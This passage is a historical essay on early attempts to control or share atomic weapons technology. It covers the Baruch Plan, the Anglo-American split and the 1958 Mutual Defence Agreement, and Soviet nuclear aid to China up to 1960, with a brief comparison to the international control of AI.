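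Espionage made later bargaining harder. Stalin had learned from his spies that his allies were secretly building the bomb without him. When Truman mentioned a powerful new weapon at the Potsdam conference in July 1945, Stalin asked no questions. American officials still expected to offer atomic information in return for Soviet concessions, without knowing how much Moscow already had. In February 1946, news broke of a Soviet atomic spy ring in Canada. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of early attempts to control atomic weapons, find that public and official support for international control then dropped sharply. They also note that historians disagree about how much the spying changed American policy.

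### From Stimson's offer to the Acheson–Lilienthal report

American policy had changed several times by then. In late 1944 Stimson wanted to share atomic information with the Soviet Union only if it liberalised its rule at home. By September 1945, about to retire, he had dropped that condition and proposed a direct offer. If the Soviets agreed not to develop the bomb, the Americans and British would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and promise not to use their own bombs. He told Truman that the only way to make a man trustworthy was to trust him.

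Bush preferred to go step by step. Under his November 1945 plan, the powers would first exchange basic science, then admit inspectors while gradually exchanging information on raw materials and plants. The United States would give up its bombs last. Secretary of State James Byrnes took a version of this plan to Moscow in December, and Stalin agreed to set up a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

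Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department to prepare an American proposal. David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power authority, led its consultants, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the most influential of them. Their work, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer, Thomas and colleagues, 1946), was published in March 1946 and started from the view that inspection alone could not work. As long as governments ran their own uranium mines and reactors, each would suspect the others of using them for bombs, and inspectors would have to prove that every legal plant had no illegal purpose.

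The consultants proposed to take the dangerous work away from governments and give it to an international Atomic Development Authority. The Authority would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, run the plants that made bomb material, and be the only body allowed to study atomic explosives. Governments could still do other research and run safer reactors under licence. Anyone other than the Authority found mining uranium would be breaking the rules, whatever the purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants around the world, so that no government would gain a great advantage if the scheme collapsed and governments seized the plants on their own soil.

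The plan was a restraint agreement built around a joint project. The scientists who ran the Authority would know enough about bombs to recognise when someone was building one. The consultants also hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another isotope, so that nobody could readily use it in a bomb. Other scientists immediately doubted this would work, and later experience proved them right.

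The report said much less about how to move to international control. Control of raw materials had to come first. Governments would negotiate the timing of everything else, including the handover of the American plants and bombs. The consultants accepted that early disclosures might save a rival "a year or so", but assured American readers that if the plan broke down at any point, the United States would still be in a "favorable position".

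### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Baruch, who had led the rubber inquiry, to present the plan, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's proposals. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), his speech to the commission on 14 June 1946, kept the Authority but left more room for private companies in mining and refining.

Baruch's main addition was that the treaty should fix penalties in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb, separating bomb material or seizing one of the Authority's plants. Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto action against itself. Baruch insisted that none should have this veto in atomic matters, because a government that seized a plant might be able to make a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

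Delegates privately called this clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann also thought it was irrelevant. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could stop it only by threatening war, which they could do whether or not the violator had a veto. But Baruch had emphasized the veto so much in public that he could hardly compromise on it.

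Baruch was also more definite about the order of events:

1. During the negotiations, the United States would disclose only what delegates needed to understand its proposals.
2. Governments would ratify a treaty and set up the Authority, which would survey the world's uranium and thorium as one of its first tasks.
3. The Authority would take control of dangerous activities in stages set by its charter.
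4. Once controls were working and punishments were in place, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its remaining know-how.

He gave no dates.

### The Soviet reply

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, then deal with control through committees under the Security Council.

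| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous activities | International ownership | International ownership or management, with more room for private mining and refining | National, with a promise not to make bombs |
| Checking | Inspectors look mainly for illegal mining | Similar, starting with a survey of raw materials | A committee under the Security Council |
| Penalties | None fixed; other states get warning and can respond | Fixed in advance, with no veto | Left to each country's own laws, with the veto kept |
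| American bombs | Given up at a time to be negotiated | Given up after controls work | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |

Only the United States had bombs to destroy, and it would have had to destroy them before anyone had shown that inspection worked. Historians generally think Moscow expected a refusal and made the offer for propaganda.

Even so, the Soviet objections to Baruch's plan had substance. The newspaper *Pravda* asked why the Americans should go on making bombs through most of the transition. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, predicted that any international authority would in practice be American. The United States and its friends did dominate the United Nations at the time, so without a veto the Soviet Union could expect to lose votes about what happened on its own territory.

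Soviet documents in Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely without necessarily wanting an agreement. In late October 1946, Molotov cabled Stalin about a speech he planned to give in New York, calling for general disarmament and a ban on atomic weapons. On 7 November he suggested adding an international control body, to be created through the Security Council, which was a concession on control but left the veto in place.

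At the end of December the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a refusal. Moscow's stated reason, according to OSTI, was that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. Talks continued without result until the United Nations suspended them in November 1949 (Wu 1972, in *The Baruch Plan*), three months after the first Soviet test.

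### Why the plan failed

The plan's order of steps put most of the risk on the Soviet Union. Henry Wallace, then Secretary of Commerce, told Truman in July 1946 that the Soviets had only two cards to bargain with, American ignorance of their research and of their uranium. Baruch was asking them to disclose both their research and their uranium before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could walk away after the survey of raw materials having given up little. They present the survey as one of Baruch's changes, but the imbalance predated him, since the Acheson–Lilienthal report had already made raw materials the Authority's first job.

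Under the American plan, the United States would give up its bombs last. It would lose little if the Soviets cheated, so it could sign without trusting them much. The Soviets would be exposed for years, so they needed to be nearly certain of American good faith. Gromyko's plan reversed the order, which meant the Americans would need to trust the Soviets more.

Inspection would have been hard to accept whenever it came. Stalin did not want foreigners travelling around the country, and openness might have weakened his regime as well as its defences. Several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and one obstacle was that their planners did not know where the targets were. A survey of Soviet mines and plants would have revealed them. The Americans also had something to hide, since one war plan of January 1946 assumed 196 atomic bombs when the country had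 about seven. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspection could have satisfied the Americans without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's survival, a severe case of the transparency-security trade-off.

Better terms might not have helped, because Stalin had already decided to build a bomb. He gave the programme the state's full backing after Hiroshima, and thought he could catch up or rely on larger conventional forces until then. Gromyko said some forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the programme. A recollection that late is not strong evidence by itself, but it fits what the Soviet government did throughout the talks.

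American sincerity is harder to judge, because officials wanted different things. Lilienthal's consultants appear to have believed in their plan. Byrnes had set up the committee partly to keep Congress from controlling atomic diplomacy. Truman was interested in international control at first, but according to Los Alamos National Laboratory he would not give up American bombs without a guarantee that the Soviets could not build their own. Baruch and his advisers thought their plan was the most the United States could safely offer, and preferred no agreement to a weaker one. On 1 July 1946, less than three weeks after Baruch's speech, the US Navy and Army tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by then the administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda purposes.

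Overconfidence made refusing to share the technology seem low-risk. General Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually said that the Soviets would need about twenty years to build a bomb. He relied partly on a secret Anglo-American effort to buy up uranium. In December 1945 he claimed that this effort controlled 97% of world output, and few officials knew enough about it to challenge him. If Truman's advisers had expected a Soviet bomb in 1949, they would have valued the monopoly less and perhaps offered more to get a treaty.

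Distrust led the Soviets to see inspectors as spies and the Americans to insist on keeping their bombs until the end, and fear of the United States was surely one reason Stalin wanted a bomb. But distrust does not explain the failure by itself, because there may have been no treaty that both Stalin and Truman preferred to none. Britain trusted the United States far more than the Soviet Union did, yet it also wanted its own bomb. Its delegate voted for the plan, but the government was unenthusiastic. Ernest Bevin, the Foreign Secretary, supposedly said, "Let's forget the Baroosh and get on with the fissle", meaning the British bomb (Kimball).

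### Lessons for later technologies

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning it had more than enough causes. They think clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved the plan. Success would, in their view, have required a very different world, such as one in which the two powers had similar forces and so could give up similar things at each stage, had fewer conflicts in Europe and Asia, or in which the Soviet Union was willing to accept junior status. Few of these changes are about trust itself, although some would have made trust easier. The argument is better documented for Washington than for Moscow, because historians have had much less evidence from the Soviet side.

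More hopefully, Zaidi and Dafoe argue that a frightening new technology can lead even officials who care mainly about national power to give radical plans serious support. Within a year of Hiroshima, the only country with the bomb had officially proposed to hand the technology to an international body, an idea that would have sounded absurd before the war. But such support is fragile. Many of those officials had only a weak preference for international control and dropped it when relations with Moscow worsened. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore advise advocates to build coalitions of people with different motives, and to look for allies among officials close to retirement, who, like Stimson, have less to lose. They also warn against letting a few people control the secret information, as Groves did, because nobody else can then correct their mistakes.

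Zaidi and Dafoe's study is partly about artificial intelligence, which they expect to be harder to control than nuclear technology in several ways. Private companies develop AI, it is already in wide use, and inspectors would find it harder to check than reactors and bomb tests. A country that can reliably retaliate gains little from more nuclear weapons, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having. However, they judged in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other than Washington and Moscow had in 1946, and had less sharply opposed interests.

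## Britain and America after 1945: how close allies stopped sharing and began again

In August 1946, Congress made it a crime to give Britain most atomic secrets, although Britain and the United States continued to break codes together. Close atomic cooperation did not return until 1958.

### The promise at Hyde Park

Roosevelt and Churchill initialled the Hyde Park aide-mémoire, a private note, in September 1944. It extended their countries' military and commercial collaboration beyond the war "unless and until terminated by joint agreement", so on paper neither country could end it alone.

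Roosevelt had not consulted the officials who would have to carry out his agreement with Churchill. On 22 September 1944 he told Vannevar Bush that he wanted complete exchange with the British after the war, apparently on the basis, Bush recorded, that the bomb was for use "jointly or not at all". Bush kept quiet in front of Lord Cherwell, but the next day he called the situation "highly dangerous" in a memorandum printed by Atomic Archive. He recalled that Roosevelt had acted much the same way before signing the Quebec Agreement.

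Two days later Bush warned Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, that if Britain and America tried to keep the bomb to themselves, the Soviet Union might start a secret programme, leading to "a clash, say 20 years from now" (Atomic Archive). Stimson was also worried but doubted that he could hold Roosevelt's attention long enough to discuss it. Bush's memoranda from that week mention talks at Quebec but no signed note, so he probably did not know that Roosevelt had already put the promise in writing.

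Roosevelt died in April 1945, and when a British representative raised the note that June, the Americans could not find their copy. Stimson asked the British for a copy, and Churchill had the Air Ministry photograph the note and send it to the Potsdam conference with "a trusted officer", as he explained in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. General Groves doubted that it was genuine. The original turned up years later among the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide, apparently because someone had thought "tube alloys", the British code name for the bomb project, referred to naval guns.

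Finding the note sooner would probably not have helped Britain much. It was not a treaty, the Senate had never seen it, and Harry Truman could decide for himself whether to honour it.

### Three leaders and one vague phrase

Clement Attlee, who had replaced Churchill as Prime Minister, went to Washington in November 1945 to get a promise from Truman. The two leaders and the Canadian Prime Minister, Mackenzie King, signed a short memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. American officials did not intend to interpret it generously. In *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview* (Johnson, 1989), Arneson, an army officer who helped with the drafting, said that Groves sent him to meet the British and told him "don't give an inch, but be polite about it".

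By April 1946 the two sides openly disagreed about what the phrase meant. Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own atomic plants during the war as part of a division of labour, and was now entitled to American help in building them. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him it meant plutonium reactor designs. Attlee asked Mackenzie King to support the British reading, but King declined, according to a note in State Department files (1946).

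*Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a later State Department memorandum by Arneson, gives two American objections to atomic cooperation with Britain. The United Nations Charter required members to register new agreements, and publishing an atomic pact with Britain could have embarrassed the United States while it was proposing international control. The Americans also did not want to help build plutonium reactors in a country so exposed to attack. The United States had withheld the Norden bombsight from Britain in 1940 out of a similar fear.

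Attlee complained that the Americans cooperated readily on uranium, where they gained, but not on information, where Britain would gain. Joint buying of ore continued throughout the dispute, which supports his complaint. His own position was also awkward. In *Dissenting Visions*, a study of British atomic policy in 1945 and 1946, Roitto (2015) argues that Attlee's government moved from publicly supporting international control to seeking secret cooperation with the Americans, and that questions in Parliament made this harder.

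### The McMahon Act

On 1 August 1946, Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after Senator Brien McMahon. It moved the atomic programme from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created a category of secrets called "Restricted Data", which covered making atomic weapons, producing the material for them, and using that material for power.

The act made no exception for wartime partners. In February 1947 Dean Acheson told British and Canadian representatives that the act barred exchanges even on industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed (State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947)). The talks on international control were failing, so the ban was in effect indefinite. British scientists still working in the United States could no longer see papers they had written days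 earlier.

The senators who drafted the McMahon Act did not know what Roosevelt had promised. McMahon said publicly in 1952 that the nature of the wartime agreements "was not disclosed to me and my colleagues". Churchill had shown him the Quebec Agreement at the British Embassy that January, and later told Parliament that McMahon had said, "If we had seen this agreement there would have been no MacMahon Act" (Hansard (1954)). Churchill blamed Attlee for not making sure that the Americans saw it. Attlee answered that he had no reason to suspect that Truman's officials were withholding it from Congress.

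American officials had kept the wartime arrangements from Congress, and they continued to do so after the McMahon Act took effect. At the February 1947 meeting, Acheson still spoke of telling the congressional committees only if necessary. When he did tell them, on 12 May 1947, several members walked out, furious that the United States needed British consent to use its own bomb. McMahon's remark to Churchill is therefore hard to take at face value. If the senators had known in 1946, they might have made an exception for Britain or rejected the whole bargain. The arrest of Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union in Canada, had also strengthened the case for secrecy while they were drafting the act.

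The quarrel began before the act. Truman had refused Attlee the reactor designs more than three months before he signed it. But the act made the refusal much harder to reverse, because a friendlier President would now have to persuade Congress.

### What Britain gave up in 1948

By 1947 the Americans wanted something from Britain again. Their atomic programme was running short of uranium, while Britain, which had split new ore equally with the United States since July 1946, had accumulated more than 3,000 tons that it could not yet use. Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper also wanted to end the British veto on using the bomb. According to *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)*, Vandenberg said that if the talks failed he would have to propose conditions on American aid to Britain.

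Robert Lovett, the Under Secretary of State, did not want to trade aid for uranium. He thought no British government would give up such an asset for a sum too small to relieve its financial crisis. His colleague George Kennan hoped for a lasting arrangement based on "mutual confidence" instead of a single deal (State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947)). But even if no one mentioned it, the British knew how much they depended on American money and protection.

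The Cabinet had ordered the British negotiators not to ship any of the stockpile. The Americans told them that no Western country could feel secure if bomb production slowed. Halfway through the talks, the British went home to consult ministers and returned ready to give way. The Canadians sat on the British side of the table, but in London they privately supported some of the American arguments.

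On 7 January 1948, Britain, the United States and Canada agreed on a *modus vivendi*, an informal arrangement recorded in a committee's minutes so that it would not need the Senate's approval. Britain gave up its veto over the American use of the bomb. It also let the United States have all the ore from the Belgian Congo for two years and agreed to run down its own stockpile. In return, the United States dropped the clause that let the President limit Britain's commercial use of atomic energy. The three countries would exchange information in nine agreed areas, as far as their laws allowed.

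In *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)* (1948), a draft of his report to Congress, Lovett described the exchange of information as "heavily loaded in our favor". He was trying to win over a suspicious committee, but the terms support his description. They also contradict Attlee's 1954 statement to Parliament that his government had not abandoned its claims under the Quebec Agreement.

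Even the nine agreed areas caused trouble. In the summer of 1948 Cyril Smith, an American metallurgist, went to Britain to discuss one of them, the metallurgy of plutonium. When some American officials and senators found out, they decided the subject was too close to weapons work. According to Arneson, the Atomic Energy Commission tracked Smith down in Scotland before he had told the British anything.

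### The talks of 1949 and Fuchs's arrest

Early in 1949 American officials proposed a closer partnership in which the United States and Canada would make most of the bombs and Britain would store components for some of them. Truman put the idea to congressional leaders on 14 July. Senators William Knowland and Eugene Millikin responded by offering to resign from the joint committee on atomic energy, McMahon told Acheson (Acheson 1949, *Memo of Telephone Conversation*). The other members mostly agreed to let the talks begin, provided they could reject the result.

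The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb that August, which gave both countries more reason to pool their work. In November Arneson visited Britain's atomic plants with two colleagues. The Americans wanted Britain to stop building a third reactor, limit its uranium separation and have most of its bombs made in Canada. Arneson summed up the British answer as "Nuts to that; we'll build them wherever we like". Forty years later he admitted that the American demands had been unrealistic.

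Early in 1950 the British arrested Klaus Fuchs after he confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. They had vouched for him when he joined the Manhattan Project, and he had since become a senior scientist at Harwell, their atomic research centre. Arneson told Johnson that Britain and America had been close to a new agreement, but that the arrest "was the end of it". He is probably right about the timing, but his claim that they were close is less convincing, because the two countries still disagreed about where Britain could build its bombs, and Congress might have rejected any agreement they signed.

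Fuchs's arrest gave the Americans good reason to doubt that Britain could keep a secret. Refusing to share could still protect new work, though not what Fuchs had already given away, and in the same week as his confession Truman ordered his scientists to pursue the hydrogen bomb. In 1951 Donald Maclean fled to Moscow. He had been one of the British secretaries to the committee that handled the two countries' atomic relations, and had signed the minutes of the February 1947 meeting on the McMahon Act.

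### Britain builds its own

On 8 January 1947, Attlee and a handful of ministers had secretly decided to build a British bomb. Parliament learned of it in May 1948. The ministers feared that the United States might withdraw from Europe again, as it had after the First World War, and that Britain would no longer count as a great power without the bomb. They also wanted a British bomb because American help had ended. Britain was not entirely open with its ally either. Arneson recalled that it first told the State Department about the weapons programme in March 1948, through Maclean, two months after the *modus vivendi*.

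William Penney, one of the British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, led the team that designed Britain's first atomic bomb. After talks about using the American test site in Nevada failed, Britain exploded the bomb on 3 October 1952 aboard an old frigate off the Australian coast.

British officials hoped this would persuade the Americans to share again. But less than a month later the United States tested a hydrogen device, which gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms and can be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb. Congress saw little to gain from Britain. Churchill, Prime Minister again since 1951, was still bitter. Before he met President Dwight Eisenhower in Bermuda in December 1953, a British diplomat warned the State Department that Churchill felt the United States had gone back on the wartime terms.

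A new atomic energy law in 1954 let the Americans tell allies more about what their weapons could do and how to defend against them, but still didn't let them share the designs. In July that year the British Cabinet decided to build a hydrogen bomb, partly in the hope that it would persuade the Americans to start sharing again. The head of the Royal Navy wanted Britain to be able to claim a place in the "Allied H-Club".

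The first British attempts at a hydrogen bomb, in the Pacific in May and June 1957, fell well short of a megaton, the force of a million tons of TNT. In November, a bomb code-named Grapple X reached about 1.8 megatons. Another the following April was more powerful and got most of its energy from fusion. Further tests in August and September 1958 showed that British scientists had mastered the technology.

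### The 1958 agreement

Congress amended the law again in the summer of 1958, and on 3 July the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement. The amended law let the United States share weapon designs with an ally only if that ally had already "made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons", a condition that only Britain met. A congressional committee explained that the ally had to be able to make several kinds of weapon, with its own laboratories, factories and test site, and that knowing the theory and testing a few bombs would not be enough.

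Under the agreement, the two countries could exchange classified information on military reactors and nuclear weapons, including weapon design. Each had to protect what it received and could not pass it to others without permission. The United States also agreed to sell Britain a nuclear submarine reactor and its fuel. A 1959 amendment allowed the transfer of nuclear materials and non-nuclear parts of weapons. Britain later supplied plutonium in return for American enriched uranium and tritium, a form of hydrogen used in weapons.

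Under the agreement, the Americans gave Britain the design details of one of their hydrogen bombs, but not complete warheads. British engineers built their own version of the American bomb in place of the one they had been developing, even though Britain had spent years proving that it could design such weapons alone.

### Why cooperation returned

The order of events helps to separate the causes.

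| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1952 | Britain announces "positive vetting", which involves active enquiries into the backgrounds of people with access to the most sensitive secrets |
| November 1956 | American financial pressure forces Britain to halt its attack on Egypt in the Suez crisis |
| March 1957 | Eisenhower and the new Prime Minister, Harold Macmillan, meet in Bermuda |
| 4 October 1957 | The Soviet Union launches Sputnik, the first artificial satellite |
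| 25 October 1957 | Eisenhower promises Macmillan to ask Congress to change the law |
| 8 November 1957 | Grapple X, the first successful British hydrogen bomb |
| 2 July 1958 | The amended law takes effect |

Sputnik best explains the timing. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit suggested that Soviet missiles would soon be able to reach American cities, and it shook Americans' confidence that they were ahead. Eisenhower made his promise three weeks later. He had long thought the McMahon Act unfair to Britain, but until then he had not pressed Congress to allow the sharing of weapon designs.

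Eisenhower promised to seek a change in the law on nuclear sharing two weeks before Grapple X, Britain's first successful hydrogen bomb test, so the bomb cannot explain his promise. It mattered more in Congress, because telling Britain how to build a hydrogen bomb gave away much less once Britain had built one, and the Americans could expect to learn something in return. The law's condition that an ally must already have made substantial progress on nuclear weapons also reassured members who did not want to help create new nuclear powers.

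Better vetting removed an objection to sharing and was probably necessary after Fuchs and Maclean, but it was clearly not enough. Congress still withheld weapon designs in 1954, and the better vetting had been in place for more than five years by the time Eisenhower made his promise.

Suez is harder to reconcile with the idea that sharing depends on a long period of unbroken trust. Britain had secretly planned the attack with France and Israel and misled Eisenhower about it. Twenty months after Britain halted the attack, the United States agreed to share its most sensitive weapon designs with the British. Macmillan's wartime work with Eisenhower in North Africa helped the two men repair relations quickly. But Eisenhower had earlier been on good terms with Churchill too, and they had not obtained anything similar from Congress.

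France was also an American ally facing the Soviet Union, and it tested its own bomb in 1960, but it did not get an agreement like Britain's. A common threat and a working bomb were therefore not enough by themselves. Washington had more confidence in Britain's politics and security than in France's, and British and American officials had worked together for years on atomic matters and intelligence. These ties did not keep cooperation going in 1946, but they probably helped Britain get an exception in 1958 that the Americans did not extend to others.

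### The agreement today

The agreement is still in force. Its provisions on transferring nuclear materials and equipment once had an end date, which the two governments extended every ten years. They removed it in an amendment of 25 July 2024, according to IPFM, an international group of nuclear experts, in *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024). The change took effect on 14 November 2024, and the following year the defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that the agreement was now "enduring in its entirety" (Pollard (2025), in *USA*).

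It supports Britain's Trident missile system, submarine reactors and warhead programme, as President Joe Biden told Congress in a letter quoted in Arms Control Association's *UK, U.S. Seek Indefinite Extension of Nuclear Cooperation Pact*. The amendment went to Congress and Parliament before it took effect, unlike the note that Roosevelt and Churchill initialled at Hyde Park.

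## Soviet help for China's atomic bomb, 1955–1960

When Britain and the United States signed their agreement on weapon designs in July 1958, Soviet bomb designers were in China, teaching Chinese scientists how an atomic bomb works. The Soviet Union and China had been treaty allies since 1950. They shared an ideology and a main enemy, but had little experience of working together as equals. All the Soviet nuclear specialists had gone home by August 1960, and China tested its own bomb in October 1964.

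### Civil help with a military purpose

Stalin offered China the protection of Soviet nuclear weapons but not the means to build them. In October 1954 Mao Zedong asked Nikita Khrushchev for help with a nuclear programme. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia 2012), a study based largely on Chinese archives and interviews, says the request surprised Khrushchev. He advised Mao to spend the money on China's economy, then offered a small research reactor. The study argues that he made the offer because he wanted Mao's support against his rivals in Moscow, with whom he was still competing to succeed Stalin.

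Soviet nuclear officials had their own reasons for helping China. *Reconsidering “Eternal Brotherhood”* (Ichikawa, 2019) describes a letter of April 1954 in which Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, and the minister responsible for it proposed sending China a reactor, a cyclotron and seven tons of heavy water. They wanted to counter American nuclear aid to Western Europe, and they thought highly of several Chinese physicists. Another letter mentioned China's uranium. Khrushchev's political needs may explain why he agreed to help that autumn, but these officials had already proposed it.

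In January 1955 China's leaders secretly approved a nuclear weapons programme. Five days later the Chinese and Soviet governments agreed to prospect for uranium in China together, with the Soviet Union buying whatever China did not need. In April the Soviet Union promised China a reactor and a cyclotron, officially for economic development. Soviet officials must have known the military purpose, because the Chinese repeatedly told them that they wanted to learn how to make material for a bomb, though the Soviet side declined to respond.

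The reactor alone was a modest risk. Kurchatov had calculated that the equipment he proposed would yield at most 5 grams of plutonium a day. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms, so at that rate China would have needed more than three years to make enough for one such bomb. The training mattered more. Chinese physicists worked at a new joint institute at Dubna, near Moscow, where the Soviet Union paid half the costs and China a fifth. One of them, Wang Ganchang, recalled that whenever the Chinese did not know something, their Soviet colleagues would tell them.

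### The accord of October 1957

Moscow was slower to help with weapons. When China asked for a complete missile industry in August 1956, the Soviet leaders offered little more than some teaching and places for 50 students. The Soviets were trying to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests with the United States and Britain, and arming China would undermine the talks. But they also wanted China's support for disarmament, which they could hardly expect without giving China something.

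Khrushchev then needed Mao's support more. In the autumn of 1956 China helped him deal with revolts against Soviet control in Poland and Hungary, and in March 1957 Moscow agreed to supply China with two sample missiles based on the German V-2. In June 1957 senior colleagues tried to remove Khrushchev. He defeated them, and in early July he sent Anastas Mikoyan to China to ask for Mao's backing, which Mao gave. The chief Soviet adviser in Beijing had said in June that he must wait for instructions, but by 22 July he was telling the Chinese that Moscow would help.

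The two governments signed the accord on 15 October. The Soviet Union promised a sample atomic bomb for teaching, with blueprints. It also promised equipment for enriching uranium and the uranium compound needed to start it up, missiles and help manufacturing them, and advice on designing a test site. The Soviet official handling the talks told the Chinese that his country had never offered anyone such an agreement.

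Shen and Xia strongly believe that Khrushchev was repaying Mao for his support in the summer of 1957. But *The Secret Negotiations of N.S. Khrushchev and Mao Zedong, July-August 1958* dates Khrushchev's decision to that spring, and Ichikawa cites a Russian account of a secret agreement on a model bomb in May. If either is right, Khrushchev decided before his colleagues tried to remove him. The adviser's need for instructions in June fits Shen and Xia's date better. Either way, the offer came after China had helped him with the crises in Poland and Hungary.

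China also gave the Soviet Union political support in return for its help. According to the Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations*, China publicly backed Soviet disarmament proposals until the late 1950s while working on its own bomb.

### What the Soviet Union sent, and what it kept

In 1958 alone, 111 Soviet nuclear engineers and 43 geologists went to China. Estimates of the total number of Soviet specialists who worked on the nuclear programme range from 640, in Russian sources, to more than 1,000, according to a former Chinese vice-minister. They helped choose sites, design plants, install machinery and train its operators. The Soviet equipment included gaseous diffusion machines for enriching uranium and an electromagnetic separator, with 250 tons of magnets, that engineers had dismantled at Kurchatov's institute in Moscow. The research reactor started up in June 1958.

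From 18 June to 2 August 1958, Evgeny Negin and other specialists from Arzamas-16, the main Soviet weapons laboratory, explained the physics of a bomb, its explosive charge and its assembly to the Chinese. Each could lecture only on the part of a 1951 design that he had been responsible for. Soviet leaders had rejected a proposal to share a more advanced design. The R-2 missiles that Moscow supplied were already out of Soviet service. A general sent to train Chinese missile troops in 1959 had orders to discuss only equipment China had already received.

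Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran China's weapons programme, concluded that the Soviets meant to stay well ahead by giving China outdated equipment, and he was probably right. The restrictions limited Soviet exposure, but they also annoyed the Chinese and put Soviet scientists in an awkward position, because some had never been told what they were allowed to say.

### The quarrels of 1958

In the spring of 1958 Moscow proposed a long-wave radio station in China to communicate with Soviet submarines in the Pacific. Mao accepted the station but wanted China to pay for it and own it. In July, after the Chinese had asked for help with nuclear submarines, the Soviet ambassador suggested a joint fleet. Mao took this as an attempt to control China's coast, and Khrushchev flew to Beijing at the end of the month to calm him. Mao wanted an exchange that would give China its own submarines, not a joint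 project in which Moscow kept some control over them.

On 23 August, about three weeks after Khrushchev left, Chinese artillery began shelling Jinmen, an island held by the Chinese Nationalists. Mao had not consulted Moscow, although the United States supported the Nationalists and any war could have drawn in the Soviet Union. Khrushchev was furious, but he publicly promised China nuclear protection.

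During the fighting, a Nationalist aircraft fired an American-made Sidewinder heat-seeking missile that landed in China without exploding. Soviet advisers asked for the missile at a time when their country was helping China build an atomic bomb. The Chinese first ignored the request, then replied that they were studying the missile themselves. Khrushchev retaliated by withholding information on the R-12, a longer-range Soviet missile. The Sidewinder arrived months later without its infrared sensor, which the Soviets suspected the Chinese had lost or kept.

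### The withheld bomb and the withdrawal

In April 1958 Khrushchev assured Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, that the sample bomb would come quickly. After the crisis, Soviet officials found reasons to delay it. They asked the Chinese to build a special storeroom, then complained that it was not secure enough. By one Russian account, guards watched the loaded railway cars day and night for about half a year, waiting for an order to send them.

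On 20 June 1959 the Soviet leaders told China in a letter that they were withholding the bomb and its design data (Wilson Center Digital Archive, *Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee*, 1959). They argued that if Western governments found out about the transfer, it could wreck the test-ban talks in Geneva. They added that China had no material for a bomb yet and so would not need the data for at least two years, when the two sides could decide what to do. They did not mention Jinmen or the Sidewinder. Moscow had worried about the talks since 1956, but they can't be the whole explanation, because it had signed the 1957 accord while pressing for a test ban.

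China later code-named its first bomb 596, for the year and month of the letter. Soviet help continued on a smaller scale until the summer of 1960, when Moscow recalled its specialists. Five who were installing equipment at the uranium enrichment plant in Lanzhou left on 8 July, and the last nuclear specialists had gone by 23 August. The specialists took important blueprints, though some left documents for their Chinese colleagues.

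### Trust, political need or control

Khrushchev's political needs best explain when the help grew. The offers of 1954 and 1957 both came when he was vulnerable at home, and nothing suggests that Mao had become more trustworthy in between. In November 1957 Mao told a conference of communist parties in Moscow that if half of mankind died in a nuclear war, the other half would survive and the world would become socialist. The remark shocked Khrushchev, but the aid continued for another year. Mao's support raised the payoff from cooperating (R) enough for Khrushchev to accept a partner he had reason to doubt.

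Some trust was still necessary, because a leader who expected China to use its bomb against him would hardly have promised it a sample. But Soviet leaders also seem to have believed that they could stay ahead and decide how fast China advanced. The outdated designs, the proposed joint fleet and the letter of 1959 all reflect this belief. In the letter, they assumed that China would still be waiting for the data two years later.

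The end of the help is harder to explain, because Khrushchev's need and his trust declined together. By 1958 he was secure in Moscow, and the shelling of Jinmen persuaded him that Mao was reckless. Shen and Xia call the shelling the last straw. Yet Soviet officials signed a further agreement on China's nuclear industry on 29 September 1958, during the crisis, and another the following February to sell China warships, missiles and the right to manufacture them. Khrushchev also decided that China might still get the R-12, which he had withheld over the Sidewinder, but that the promise of a sample bomb had to be reconsidered. We would expect this if a state needs more trust to share technology that exposes it to more risk.

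China could also withdraw its political support at any time and still keep the knowledge the Soviet Union had given in return. Neither side could easily have fixed this flaw in the bargain. When Moscow asked China in 1958 to back a ban on nuclear tests and production, China did not reply.

### What Moscow could not take back

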